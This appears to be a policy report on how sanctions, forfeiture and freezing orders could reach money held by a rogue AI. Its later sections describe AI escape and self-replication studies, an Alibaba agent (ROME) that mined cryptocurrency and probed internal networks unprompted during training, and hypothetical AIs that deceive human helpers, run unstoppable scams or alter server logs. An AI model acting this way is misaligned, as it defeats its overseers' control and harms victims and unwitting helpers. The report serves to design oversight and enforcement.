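The 2018 working paper, also called *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, gives a more cautious result. On average, the foreign branches and subsidiaries did not change their lending, and only those in countries with low financial standards increased it relative to the others. The effects were stronger when only EU countries imposed the sanctions than when the whole UN did. This suggests that sanctions leak mainly through countries with low standards, and leak less when more countries take part.

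The study counts all lending to a country, including loans to people and companies that nobody had sanctioned, so it does not show that the banks broke the law. EU sanctions do not bind a subsidiary incorporated outside the EU, though its parent may not use it to get around them. These offices belonged to the same banking groups, which is worrying for a freeze because a bank's headquarters could obey an order while an office abroad continued to do business with the same country.

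### Russian money in Dubai

After the invasion, wealthy Russians had good reasons to buy property in Dubai. Sanctions had closed Western property markets to most oligarchs, and sellers elsewhere had become wary of Russian buyers in general. The United Arab Emirates did not enforce Western sanctions on Russians.

Dubai does not publish who owns its property. Alstadsæter and colleagues had access to leaked ownership records, but the last comprehensive ones were from early 2022. To estimate what Russians bought afterwards, they looked at estate agents, assuming that Russian buyers often prefer an agent who speaks their language. They used software to infer the nationality of about 24,000 agents from their names, which classified 3.4% as Russian. They checked the results against a property website, where 95% of the agents classified as Russian said they spoke the language.

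They then estimated what these agents would have sold without the war, using a method called synthetic control. They combined the sales of German, Iranian, Iraqi and Saudi agents, weighting each group so that the mixture closely matched the Russian agents' sales before the invasion. After the invasion, the Russian agents' sales peaked at ten times their earlier level, while sales by other agents roughly doubled.

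The difference came to about $5.9 billion between the start of 2022 and early 2024. A more cautious way of scaling up the incomplete sales records gives $2.8 billion. The researchers consider their main figure a lower bound because many Russians must have bought through agents of other nationalities. Their earlier paper, *Foreign investment in the Dubai housing market, 2020-2024* (2024), instead used Russians' share of new rental contracts and attributed $2.4 billion of finished homes and $3.9 billion of unbuilt ones to Russian buyers. The two results are similar in size, but they come from the same team and some of the same data.

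Neither figure measures sanctions evasion. The researchers could not tell how many of the buyers were under sanctions, and many Russians had moved to Dubai to escape the war or conscription. The amount of cash that changed hands was probably smaller than the value of the purchases, because nearly three quarters of the first year's surge was in property that did not exist yet, for which a buyer may pay only 10% to 20% at the start.

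The studies show that an open market can take in billions of dollars within two years of a wave of sanctions. A sanctioned person who bought a flat in Dubai could live in it or rent it out, and an EU order would not bind the land registry there. Alstadsæter and colleagues note, however, that Emirati banks may still check customers against sanctions lists, because the United States could otherwise restrict their access to dollars.

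### Who can find out who owns a company

The ownership tests work only if someone can identify the owners. Many countries have tried to make this easier by requiring companies to name their real owners in a beneficial ownership register. The United States has reduced what its register collects. The EU restricted who may use its members' registers but has since restored some access.

The American register began in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act. Around 32 million companies were supposed to report their owners to the Treasury's FinCEN unit, for use by investigators and banks. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. It kept the duty only for foreign companies that register to do business there, and even those no longer had to name American owners. A Delaware company that hides a sanctioned owner therefore does not have to report that owner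 to FinCEN. Banks still ask corporate customers who owns them, but they have no federal register of American companies' owners to check the answers against.

A 2018 EU directive opened company registers to the general public. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down public access because it interfered too much with owners' privacy, and several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days. Authorities and banks could still use the registers, but the journalists and campaigners who had used them to trace oligarchs' property no longer could.

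New EU anti-money-laundering rules, adopted in 2024, restore access to the ownership registers for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and organisations that work against financial crime. Member states had until July 2026 to put this into national law. The registers must also check their entries against sanctions lists and mark companies connected with listed people. From July 2027, foreign companies that own property in the EU will have to register their owners too. The court has supported wider disclosure in other cases, and largely sided with Italy on requiring firms that hold assets for others to reveal who is behind them, according to Courthouse News' *EU court backs Italy push to unmask fiduciary trusts*.

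The new rules generally count someone as a beneficial owner from 25% of a company, which is a poor match for the sanctions tests. If three listed people each owned 20%, their combined 60% would be enough to block the company under the American rule. But the register might not name any of them, because each owns less than 25%, unless they controlled the company in some other way. The register also depends on what companies report, so a nominee who claims to be the real owner will appear as such until somebody checks.

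Property is harder to trace than bank accounts. Tax authorities automatically exchange information about foreign accounts, but not about foreign homes. When Alstadsæter and colleagues compared leaked Dubai records with Norwegian tax data, they found Norwegian taxpayers had failed to declare nearly 80% of their properties there. Estate agents in the Emirates filed only 405 reports of suspicious transactions between July 2020 and June 2023, a period with over 300,000 property sales.

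Banks and other firms also need a reason to look behind the name on an account. In the year to April 2025, OFSI imposed only about £500,000 in penalties, while firms had reported £28.7 billion frozen. RUSI's *Sanctions are a National Priority but Where is the Data* argues that enforcement in Britain and the EU gives little sign that sanctions are the priority both governments say they are. But OFSI is relying less on firms to report their own mistakes. It identified 151 cases from other sources that year, up from 108 the year before.

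## Freezing property when there is no legal person to name

The ownership tests all lead back to somebody a government has named on a sanctions list. If they led to an AI instead, the government would have to name the AI or use a power that doesn't require it to name anyone.

### The American emergency powers act

The 1977 act that Carter used against Iran is still the main basis for American freezes. OFAC usually applies it by listing names, but the text, in the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, does not require a list. The act does require that the threat come wholly or substantially from outside the United States and that a foreign country or national have some interest in the property.

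Suppose an AI escaped from a laboratory in California, ran on servers in Virginia and kept $2 million at a bank in Ohio. The AI would have no nationality, so if the money came from American customers, probably no foreigner would have an interest in it and the president could not use the act to block it. If the AI had stolen the money from a French company, the company would still have a claim to it, which would meet the act's requirement of a foreign interest. The president would also have to argue that the threat came from abroad, perhaps because copies of the AI were running there.

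One part of the act has no such limit. It lets the president regulate "any transactions in foreign exchange" within American jurisdiction, whoever owns the money. This power could stop the AI from changing its dollars into euros, but the AI could still pay an American cloud company in dollars.

### Whether an AI counts as a person or an entity

OFAC uses the definitions in its regulations when it lists a target. The *Global Terrorism Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR, 2003) contain typical definitions. A "person" is an individual or an entity, and an "entity" is a partnership, association, corporation, "or other organization, group, or subgroup".

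A government lawyer could use the last few words of the definition to argue that a thousand copies of an AI, dividing work among themselves, are an organisation or a group. Terrorist groups rarely incorporate, so the definition cannot depend on legal personality, which is the capacity to have rights and duties of one's own. Even one copy in Frankfurt might make the group foreign, because the regulations treat an entity as foreign unless it is organised solely under American law or exists solely in the United States.

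The argument would probably fail because everything else in the definition is something that people form, and judges usually read a general word at the end of a list in light of the examples before it. OFAC's definitions also cannot broaden the act, which requires that a foreign country or national have an interest in the property.

The EU's wording is more flexible. Its freezes apply to listed "natural or legal persons, entities or bodies". Natural persons are human beings, and legal persons are organisations the law treats as persons, such as companies. The EU has used "entities or bodies" to list armed groups that have no legal personality, and its founding treaty also allows sanctions against "groups or non-State entities". That last phrase doesn't refer to people, so it is probably the easiest to apply to an AI. The Council would still have to adopt the measure as foreign policy, which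 would be awkward if the AI came from a laboratory inside the EU.

If the Council listed an AI as an entity, it would also have to explain why the AI could not sue to challenge the freeze. In 2007 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, that an organisation that exists enough for the EU to freeze its assets also exists enough to challenge the freeze.

Even if a sanctions listing of the AI were valid, banks would have no customer name to match against it. The listing would still be useful against the AI's helpers, because knowingly dealing with the AI would be illegal and officials could also list the people and companies that worked for it.

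### Listing the people and companies that serve an AI

The best argument that sanctions could cover an AI works even if the AI is not a person. Under the terrorism regulations, the Treasury can list anyone who acts for a person already on the list. It can also list anyone who has materially supported an act of terrorism, even if nobody has identified the terrorist. President Obama's 2015 order on cyberattacks similarly covers the people responsible for certain attacks and those who gave them material support.

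A president could therefore declare an emergency over thefts and hacking by uncontrolled AI systems and authorise the Treasury to list anyone who supported those activities. The order would describe the AI as the source of the harm but not list it.

Suppose an AI paid a man in Cyprus to set up a trading company, and the company opened an account in New York to receive stolen money. OFAC could list the man and the company for supporting the thefts, and the bank would have to block the account. The foreign connection would be easy to show because the man and the company are both Cypriot. The terrorism regulations count computers, communications equipment, false documents and technical data as support, so a similar order could cover a forger or a hosting firm.

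The Treasury might also be able to freeze an American company's assets. In 2002 a federal appeals court let it freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in property that an American corporation legally owned.

The usual ground for listing a supporter, as the eCFR gives it, does not require the supporter to have known whom they were helping. This makes it effective against an AI that deceives its helpers, but harsh on the helpers. A freelance bookkeeper who thought she was working for an ordinary exporter could have her own savings blocked.

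OFAC's *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property* (2024) describes a narrower option, an order that blocks particular property while officials investigate whether to list its owner. OFAC can send the order straight to the bank without publishing it, and have the bank tell the customer. In the Cypriot example, the bank could block the New York account first, and officials could decide later whether to list the man. Keeping the order unpublished would also avoid warning the AI's other helpers, at least until the bank notified the customer.

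All of these methods need a human or a company to list. They would take time to repeat if the AI replaced each blocked company with a new one, and they would not work if the AI held cryptocurrency itself without using a company.

### Code that nobody owns

An American court has ruled on whether the government can block software that runs without an owner. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a cryptocurrency network that carry out transactions automatically. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change or remove at least 20 of these programs. OFAC sanctioned the service in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

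In November 2024 the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that OFAC could not block Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that an owner must have at least some control over it. Nobody could alter these programs or keep anyone else from using them, so they were not property. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash itself was an entity.

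The ruling still allows an AI's money to be frozen, because dollars and bitcoin can be owned even if the AI that controls them cannot legally own anything. The AI's own software would usually count as property too, because the company that developed it has rights in it. The ruling probably does not cover programs that an organisation can still change, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*.

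An AI might handle its payments through a published program that no one can change. OFAC could not block such a program under this ruling, and blocking it would not achieve much. Willett pointed out that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money from Tornado Cash while it was under sanctions.

### Suing the property

In an in rem action, the government sues the property itself and doesn't need to accuse its owner. The defendant in the Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025) is "approximately 127,271 bitcoin", worth about $15 billion when prosecutors filed the case that October. The prosecutors are seeking forfeiture, a form of confiscation.

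The process usually begins with a seizure. An agent shows a judge that the property is probably connected with a crime, and the judge issues a warrant. In a smaller case, the Department of Justice's *United States v. 4,992,845.06 USDT Virtual Currency* (2025), the FBI traced two fraud victims' money to nine wallets. It got a warrant and seized the stablecoins in August 2024 with help from Tether, which issues them.

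Bitcoin has no issuer, so the government has to get the secret keys or persuade someone who has them to transfer the coins. Prosecutors say the 127,271 bitcoin were in wallets whose keys belonged to Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group, which Britain has linked to human rights abuses. They accuse him of running compounds in Cambodia where captive workers defrauded people online. He denies the charges.

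Nobody outside the US government seems to know how it got the coins. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that someone took them in December 2020 from LuBian, a bitcoin mining business, and that they stayed almost untouched until June 2024, when they moved to new wallets. When it filed the complaint, the government revealed that it had them. If its agents can take coins from an owner who keeps his own keys, they have good reason not to explain how.

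After seizing the property, prosecutors file a complaint setting out the crime and the property's connection to it. In the bitcoin case, they allege that the coins are the proceeds of wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications) or were involved in money laundering. They do not need to convict Chen first. They did indict him, and the Treasury sanctioned him the same day, according to the Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*.

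Next, the government notifies anyone who may have a claim. It normally publishes an announcement and writes to people who seem to have an interest in the property. In the stablecoin case, its letter of 2 April 2025 began "Dear Owner of Cryptocurrency Wallet" and listed the nine wallet addresses. The recipients had 35 days to file a claim. Prosecutors had the names of two possible claimants, but they can use the same form of letter for an owner they know only by a wallet.

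Anyone who claims the property has to explain their interest in it, and a large sum attracts many claimants. Dozens of parties, including Chen, have claimed the 127,271 bitcoin. Some are victims of terrorism who have won judgments against Iran and say that the coins were mined there. In March 2026, a judge allowed September 11 claimants to pursue the coins, according to Law360's updated case page, *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 bitcoin (BTC)* (2025). Lawyers for the scam victims are also looking for ways to recover their clients' money, according to ICIJ's *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*.

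If a valid claim remains, the government must prove that the property is more likely than not connected to the crime. In March 2026, Chen asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that prosecutors had not linked the coins to any crime. In June, the government was still trying to make him and Prince Group answer its written questions, according to MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026).

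If nobody files a valid claim, the government can win by default. *Forfeiture Order Issued In Suit Over Alleged North Korean 'Cryptocurrency Heist'* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge in Washington ordered the forfeiture of cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen. An AI would probably lose by default too, because it has no legal capacity to file a claim. It could pay a person to claim the money, but that person would have to swear to an interest in the property and answer questions about it.

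The slow pace of these cases would not help the AI much, since the government already has the coins when the legal argument begins. Like a freeze, the seizure stops the AI from spending them. Officials would still have to guard the coins against theft. A British officer was convicted of stealing 50 seized bitcoin, and an AI would have an obvious motive to try to steal its coins back.

### English orders against "persons unknown"

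In England, the victim of a theft can ask a court to freeze the thief's assets without knowing who the thief is. Before English judges allowed this, they had issued other kinds of orders against unnamed people. In 2003, for example, one ordered whoever had taken copies of an unpublished Harry Potter novel not to reveal what was in it.

*CMOC v Persons Unknown* (2017) extended this to freezing orders. Hackers had broken into a company's email and sent its bank false payment instructions, and the bank had paid out millions. Judge Waksman froze the worldwide assets of the "persons unknown". He reasoned that the order would also give the company grounds to demand information from the banks that received the money. As the banks identified account holders, the company could add them to the case by name. By the trial in 2018, there were about 30 defendants.

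A claimant needs a good arguable case and evidence of a real risk that the defendant will move or hide the assets. The claimant can usually get the first order in secret, but then has to notify the defendants by a method the court approves. The company in the *CMOC* case used email, Facebook Messenger and WhatsApp. In 2022 another judge let a fraud victim serve documents by sending a digital token to the wallets that had received his cryptocurrency.

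The order takes effect through the banks. A bank that knows about the order and knowingly helps someone break it is in contempt of court, even if the defendant does not yet know about the order. A claimant can therefore notify the banks before telling the defendant.

Nobody knows whether the order would be valid if the thief turned out to be an AI. It applies to persons, and "the persons who took the money" would describe nobody if no human was involved. A bank would be unwise to release the money on that basis, but a judge might eventually have to rule on the question.

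The claimant could reduce the risk by also suing whoever holds the assets. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid a ransom in bitcoin and traced most of it to the exchange Bitfinex. The judge granted an order against the unknown blackmailers and the companies behind the exchange. An exchange is a legal person with an address, so the thief's identity matters less when an exchange holds the coins.

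### Money an AI stole and money it earned

These court powers depend on somebody having done wrong. An American in rem action requires a connection to a crime, and an English freezing order normally requires a claimant with a legal claim against the defendant. The powers therefore work much better against stolen money than against money an AI earned by writing software for satisfied customers.

Forfeiture could be difficult even when an AI has stolen the money, because the forfeiture statutes require a violation of a criminal law, such as the one on wire fraud. Federal criminal laws apply to "whoever" commits the offence, and the legal definition of that word covers individuals and various organisations but does not mention software. If an AI stole money by itself, a claimant could argue that nobody had committed a crime. Prosecutors would look for a human who had knowingly laundered some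 of the money. The victims would have less trouble, because they could claim the money was still theirs without proving what the thief intended.

If the AI had earned the money, the authorities would have to find something unlawful in how it did so or in what it meant to do with the money. It might have deceived its bank by opening an account with a stolen identity, or its customers by claiming to be a human programmer. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person can commit wire fraud by lying to win a contract, even without intending to cause the customer a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the lie mattered, which could be hard if customers only cared whether the software worked. They would also have to show that a person told the lie.

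Transmitting money without a licence might be an easier offence to prove, because a business can commit it without cheating anyone. Prosecutors sought the forfeiture of money from BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange, partly on this ground, according to the law firm Dynamis LLP. If an AI earned fees by moving other people's money, investigators could have a similar case, again provided that a person or company ran the business for it.

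British law also lets the police seek a freeze before any crime has happened. Since 2024 they have been able to ask a magistrate to freeze a crypto wallet if they reasonably suspect that any person intends to use its contents for unlawful conduct. The power applies to wallets administered by a provider with a British connection. A similar power already covered bank accounts. If an AI had earned £1 million honestly and was about to pay a hacker with it, the police could seek a freeze based on the hacker's intentions.

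None of these court powers clearly applies to an AI that earns its money honestly, uses it to rent computers and has so far hurt nobody, even though people might have good reasons to want it stopped.

### Freezing an innocent owner's property to protect it

Governments have also frozen property whose owners had done nothing wrong, because someone else had taken control of the owners. The danger became clear in March 1939, when Germany occupied Prague and forced the directors of the Czechoslovak central bank to order the transfer of about 23 tonnes of gold in London to the German central bank. The gold was in the Bank for International Settlements' account at the Bank of England. The order was in proper form and came from the gold's owner, and both institutions carried it out.

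On 10 April 1940, the day after Germany invaded Denmark and Norway, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8389, which banned transactions involving Danish and Norwegian property in the United States unless the Treasury permitted them. He wanted to keep Germany from using the property or forcing its owners to bring it home. The order covered ordinary citizens and companies as well as the two governments. Roosevelt did not freeze Germany's own assets until June 1941, 14 months later.

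President Bush did the same for Kuwait, but more quickly. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990, and Bush blocked the assets of both governments at about 5 a.m. in Washington, roughly ten hours after the invasion began. The Kuwaiti order also covered any entity that claimed to be Kuwait's government, which was sensible because Iraq soon set up a puppet government there. The United States and Britain then allowed the exiled government to use its money.

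In a protective freeze, officials name the owner, whom the bank already knows, and treat all of the owner's instructions as suspect until somebody checks them. They do not have to identify the attacker or prove a crime.

A protective freeze would suit a case in which an AI had taken over accounts belonging to people and companies. If it controlled the email and payment systems of 300 firms and could imitate their directors on the phone, the banks could no longer tell real instructions from false ones. The government could give the banks the firms' names and tell them to stop all payments. It would need to know which firms the AI had taken over, but it wouldn't need to show that an AI was responsible, let alone which one.

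Deciding when to let the owners back in would be harder. In 1941 Congress gave the State Department the power to certify who could give instructions for a foreign government's account at an American bank. Officials could similarly certify who can give instructions for a company's account by having directors bring their documents to a bank branch. Checking even 300 firms this way would be slow, and checking 300,000 would take much longer.

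Under the American act, a foreign firm's account clearly qualifies for a protective freeze because a foreign national has an interest in it, but an account that belongs only to Americans, oddly, does not. For such an account, officials would have to rely on the bank's own fraud controls, a request from the owner or a court order. Most hijacked firms would want their bank to stop the payments, but someone would first have to reach the real directors.

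A protective freeze would not cover accounts the AI had opened under invented identities, because they have no innocent owner to name. It also would not cover coins the AI had already moved from the firms' accounts to its own wallet.

### What an affected owner can contest, and when

Any of these measures can affect the wrong person, who usually finds out only after losing access to the money. The legal power that officials or claimants used determines how soon the owner can object and who has to prove what.

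| Measure | First chance to object | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| American sanctions listing | After the freeze, with no deadline for a decision | The owner has to persuade OFAC to end it |
| American forfeiture | Within 35 days of a notice letter | The government has to prove the link to a crime |
| English freezing order | Usually at a hearing within a few weeks | The claimant has to justify continuing it |

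The sanctions route gives the owner the least protection. Gordon (2025), in *US Treasury Department Blacklisting and the Barriers to Delisting*, explains that OFAC needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone meets the criteria for sanctions. It can rely on press reports or on classified evidence that the person never sees. When OFAC releases its reasons, it may black out nearly all of the text.

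The owner can ask OFAC to reconsider, but a decision often takes years. One man asked in 2017 and was refused in December 2019, after he had sued over the delay. Courts rarely overrule OFAC, because they ask only whether its reasoning was sound on the evidence it had and defer to it heavily on national security. Gordon estimates that OFAC has refused about 90% of requests arguing that it lacked a sufficient basis, and knows of none that succeeded after 2017. Gordon bases this estimate on professional experience of challenging listings, because OFAC does not publish the figures.

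Mistaken identity is the main exception. The regulations include a procedure for releasing money that a bank blocked by mistake, which might help a firm with a similar name to one of the AI's companies. A firm that the AI had really used would be in a worse position, because OFAC would have identified it correctly and it would have to show that it was a victim. OFAC could license payments for its wages and rent in the meantime.

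Forfeiture gives owners a better chance to defend themselves. They can keep their property if they prove that they did not know about the crime, or that they did what they reasonably could to stop it once they knew. This would matter to a firm whose money an AI had mixed with stolen funds, since the FBI seized mixed funds in the stablecoin case. But owners may wait years to make this argument. The government seized BTC-e's assets in July 2017 and did not file its forfeiture complaint until June 2025.

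Owners who win their case may still not know how much they will get back. Britain holds 61,245 bitcoin, worth about $5 billion, connected with a fraud on Chinese investors. The coins are worth far more than the victims lost, so the victims and the government disagree about who should get the difference. On 12 October 2026 a court ruled that Chinese law governs the victims' rights, according to Daodu (2026), in *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin*.

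Innocent owners also need compensation for the harm a freeze does while it lasts. In England, someone seeking a freezing order normally has to promise to pay for any losses it causes if the court later decides the order should not have been made. Under the American emergency powers act, nobody is liable for obeying a freeze in good faith. This protection encourages banks to act quickly, but a small firm that went bankrupt during a mistaken freeze could not recover its losses from the bank.

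## How an AI could hold money and how the money could be traced to it

Freeze orders and forfeiture cases start with an account, company or wallet that somebody has already linked to the target. For a rogue AI, that link could be the hardest thing to establish. Many people and companies now let AI agents spend money for them, and a rogue AI's payments could look much like those agents' payments.

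### What AI agents can do with money

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using other software, such as a web browser or a payment service. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is responsible for it. The simplest way to let an agent pay for things is to connect it to the principal's bank account or card. For example, a company could let an agent order office supplies on the company card, up to $500 a month. The bank and the card network can still refuse any payment.

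A shop that gets an order from an agent needs evidence that the principal agreed to it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, provides this through signed digital records called mandates. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in, explains that mandates record who may do what, on whose behalf and within what limits. When the agent is ready to buy, a final mandate ties the permission to one purchase and an exact amount. Google says in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it gave the protocol away to keep it independent of any one platform.

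Another protocol, x402, lets software pay a website without first opening an account there. Suppose an agent requests a weather forecast from a site that charges five cents. The site replies with the price and a payment address. The agent signs an authorisation, usually for a transfer of USDC, a dollar stablecoin. A company called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared public ledger of crypto payments, and covers the network fee. The site then sends the forecast. Cards are poorly suited to such a small payment because a typical American online card fee, 2.9% plus 30 cents, is about six times the price of the forecast.

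The crypto exchange Coinbase created the x402 protocol and has handed it over to a new foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in July. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), the new body's 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services. The protocol can also work with cards.

To pay in stablecoins, an agent needs a wallet that it can spend from without a person approving each transfer. Agent wallets differ in who holds the secret keys. Some providers keep the keys and fund all their customers' agents from one central account, so the provider can refuse a transfer. In other arrangements, the agent's own software controls the keys, and no company has to approve the payment.

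*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. Tracing the money between wallets showed that in 21% of the payments, it went back to the same wallet or around a closed loop. In another 64%, it passed between wallets that seemed to be connected, for example because the same source had funded them. At most $20.3 million could have been real trade, and only about $188,000 demonstrably reached an identified service.

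More recent figures are no larger. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 11.6 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days in the summer of 2026, worth $639,049 altogether. A single payment of $1 million would have exceeded the month's total, so a rogue AI moving that much through this market would stand out.

Some agents have controlled larger sums outside x402. Marino and Juels mention Terminal of Truths, which received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency and promoted it until the holding was worth over $1 million. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, mistakenly sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. The agents' owners had given them the money.

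### Where a rogue AI's money could be

An AI has no identity documents, so any money it controls at a bank will be in the name of a person or a company. But creating a cryptocurrency wallet requires no registration, so software can do it.

| Form of holding | Who could refuse a transfer | Main record linking it to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Account or card of the firm or user it serves | The bank or card network | The principal's record of what the agent may spend, and the agent's logs |
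| Account taken over from somebody else | The bank | Sign-in records |
| Account of a company or person acting for the AI | The bank, or the person | Messages and payments between them and the AI |
| Stablecoins | The issuer, and any firm that keeps the keys | The public ledger and the records of exchanges |
| Cryptocurrency in self-custody | Nobody, until the coins reach an exchange or a seller | The public ledger, and any keys found on the AI's servers |
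| Prepaid computing | The cloud company, by switching off the machines | The company's billing and server logs |

A rogue AI is easiest to stop when it uses the account of the firm it serves, because the firm can withdraw its access. Misuse of that account may also be the hardest to notice, because the bank expects the AI to make payments. Two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that banks had not designed their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

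If the AI has taken over somebody else's account, the real owner may notice and complain. A bookkeeper or company director who works for the AI can help investigators more, by handing over their messages and saying who gave them instructions. But they may believe that their employer is human, so investigators would still have to find out who or what sent the instructions.

A stablecoin issuer can usually block its tokens at a chosen address. The program that keeps track of the tokens then rejects any transfer from that address, so the tokens stay in the wallet but the owner cannot spend them. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tether and American law enforcement froze about $344 million in two wallets linked to Iran's central bank.

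If the AI holds bitcoin in self-custody, meaning that it has the secret keys itself, the authorities may have to wait until it tries to spend the coins, and then persuade the exchange or the seller to refuse them. This may not take long if the AI needs to buy computing power, since most of it comes from companies that can be ordered to refuse the payment.

Prepaid computing is the least like money, because an AI that has paid a cloud company for six months of service usually can't transfer the balance to anyone else. The company can stop the service at once, which also stops any copy of the AI running on those machines. The company's logs are also among the best evidence available, because they connect the customer who paid with the software that ran.

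### Whether cryptocurrency makes an AI harder to stop

Marino and Juels argue that, because of how blockchains work, cryptocurrency gives AI agents ways to do harm that ordinary money does not. No bank stands between payer and recipient, so nobody can normally stop or undo a transfer. Wallet addresses do not carry names. Smart contracts can pay automatically when somebody meets a condition, which lets strangers do business without trusting each other.

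The paper describes three dangers in this: autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy means that an agent could keep spending after people realised it was doing harm. Anonymity means that investigators might be unable to tell which agent was behind a payment, or whether it was an agent or a human. Automaticity means that an agent could attract suppliers more easily because a smart contract guarantees their payment. A seller of computing power, for example, would not need to know who the customer was.

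For example, an operator might tell an AI agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent could then publish a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Because nobody can remove the contract, new victims could keep paying into the scheme even after the operator shuts the agent down.

Criminals already use cryptocurrency in these ways, but Marino and Juels argue that agents add to the danger because they can work on a much larger scale than people, make mistakes, and may pursue goals nobody gave them. They also accept that the protection cryptocurrency gives an agent has gaps. A freeze would have to rely on these gaps: stablecoin issuers can block tokens, exchanges can identify customers, and investigators can read the ledger.

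Juels also edited a survey of the field with the computer scientist Giulia Fanti. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) rejects the popular claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Autonomy can mean that an agent makes its own decisions or that nobody can shut it down, and a wallet provides neither. It only lets the agent pay without waiting for a person's approval, which ordinary payment systems can also do. The agent still runs on servers, and whoever administers them can switch it off however much money it has.

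The same survey warns about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody could shut down. Somebody could release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape and copy itself. The survey cites one study in which AI models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In another, models completed many, but not all, of the steps needed to set themselves up on outside servers. They had particular trouble with identity checks, which suggests that the checks were already a useful obstacle. But the survey notes that the length of task models can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

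The disagreement arises mostly because people have different situations in mind. If a known company runs the servers, switching them off is faster than a freeze and stops much more. A freeze becomes useful when the AI rents machines in several places and the authorities can find its payments before they find its servers.

### Showing that software runs an account

To justify treating the money in an account as a rogue AI's, investigators would need to establish that software runs the account, that the software is this particular AI, and that no principal authorised what it did. Some measures require less proof. A bank, for example, can hold a suspicious payment without knowing who is behind it. Whether a government can legally designate a rogue AI is a separate question.

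An account's behaviour can be evidence that software runs it. The account might make payments at all hours, respond within a fraction of a second, or send the same amount every ten minutes for a week. Identity checks can add to the suspicion, for example if the registered owner cannot explain the payments or does not exist.

Software-like behavior in an account was stronger evidence when most customers made their own payments. Now such an account may belong to a shop whose agent buys stock overnight. Ling and colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to separate real x402 trade from fake. Honest agents routinely make the rapid, regular or identical payments that researchers usually look for as signs of manipulation. Even perfectly regular timing was inconclusive, because an honest agent may be following a schedule.

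The ledger does not identify agents either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on a blockchain as any other authorised transfer of USDC. The agent and the website exchange their messages off the blockchain, so investigators would have to get those messages from the website or the facilitator.

A bank that froze every account run by software would mostly affect lawful customers. It could also miss a rogue AI that worked through people, whose accounts would not look automated. Automated behaviour can help a bank decide which accounts to examine, especially when it starts suddenly in an account that a person used to run, but it is very weak evidence that an AI is rogue.

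### Showing which AI it is

Investigators next have to connect the account with a particular AI, which means identifying the copies of the model that controlled the account and the machines they ran on. The model's name is not enough, because a company such as OpenAI runs the same model for many customers at once, and if one copy steals money, the others are not involved.

Blockchain tracing can provide a starting point for linking money to an AI. Suppose a wallet holding stolen money sends $4,000 in USDC to a cloud company. The ledger shows the time and amount, which the company can use to look up the customer it credited and the machines that customer rents. Logs from those machines may show that a program signed the payment at that time. If the program got its instructions from an AI model over the internet, the model's provider may also have a record of the request and the reply.

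Each of these records has limits. Two wallets that got their money from the same source may belong to two customers of the same wallet provider, so Ling and colleagues treat shared funding as a sign that wallets are connected but not as proof that one party controls them. A model provider's logs don't help if the AI runs its own copy of a model on rented machines. An AI with full control of a server might also be able to change the logs there, so records that someone else keeps are more trustworthy.

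Two real cases give some idea of how this works in practice. Investigators in both traced computer activity, not money, but they used the kinds of records a financial investigation would need.

The first case is ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency without being told to. *Let It Flow* (2025), the research team's paper on ROME, says that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised an alarm early one morning while the agent was still being trained. The firewall had detected attempts from the training servers to reach the company's internal network, along with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first assumed that they had misconfigured something or that an outsider had broken in.

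The alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers then compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused it.

Alibaba's own staff traced the activity using records from the firewall, the servers and the model. They had complete access to the agent but still suspected a human intruder at first. The paper does not say how long the tracing took. In an opinion article, *Rogue AI is already here*, the AI researcher Krueger (2026) complained that the law did not require AI developers to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate them. A government trying to trace a rogue AI's money might not learn about the most useful logs unless the developer came forward.

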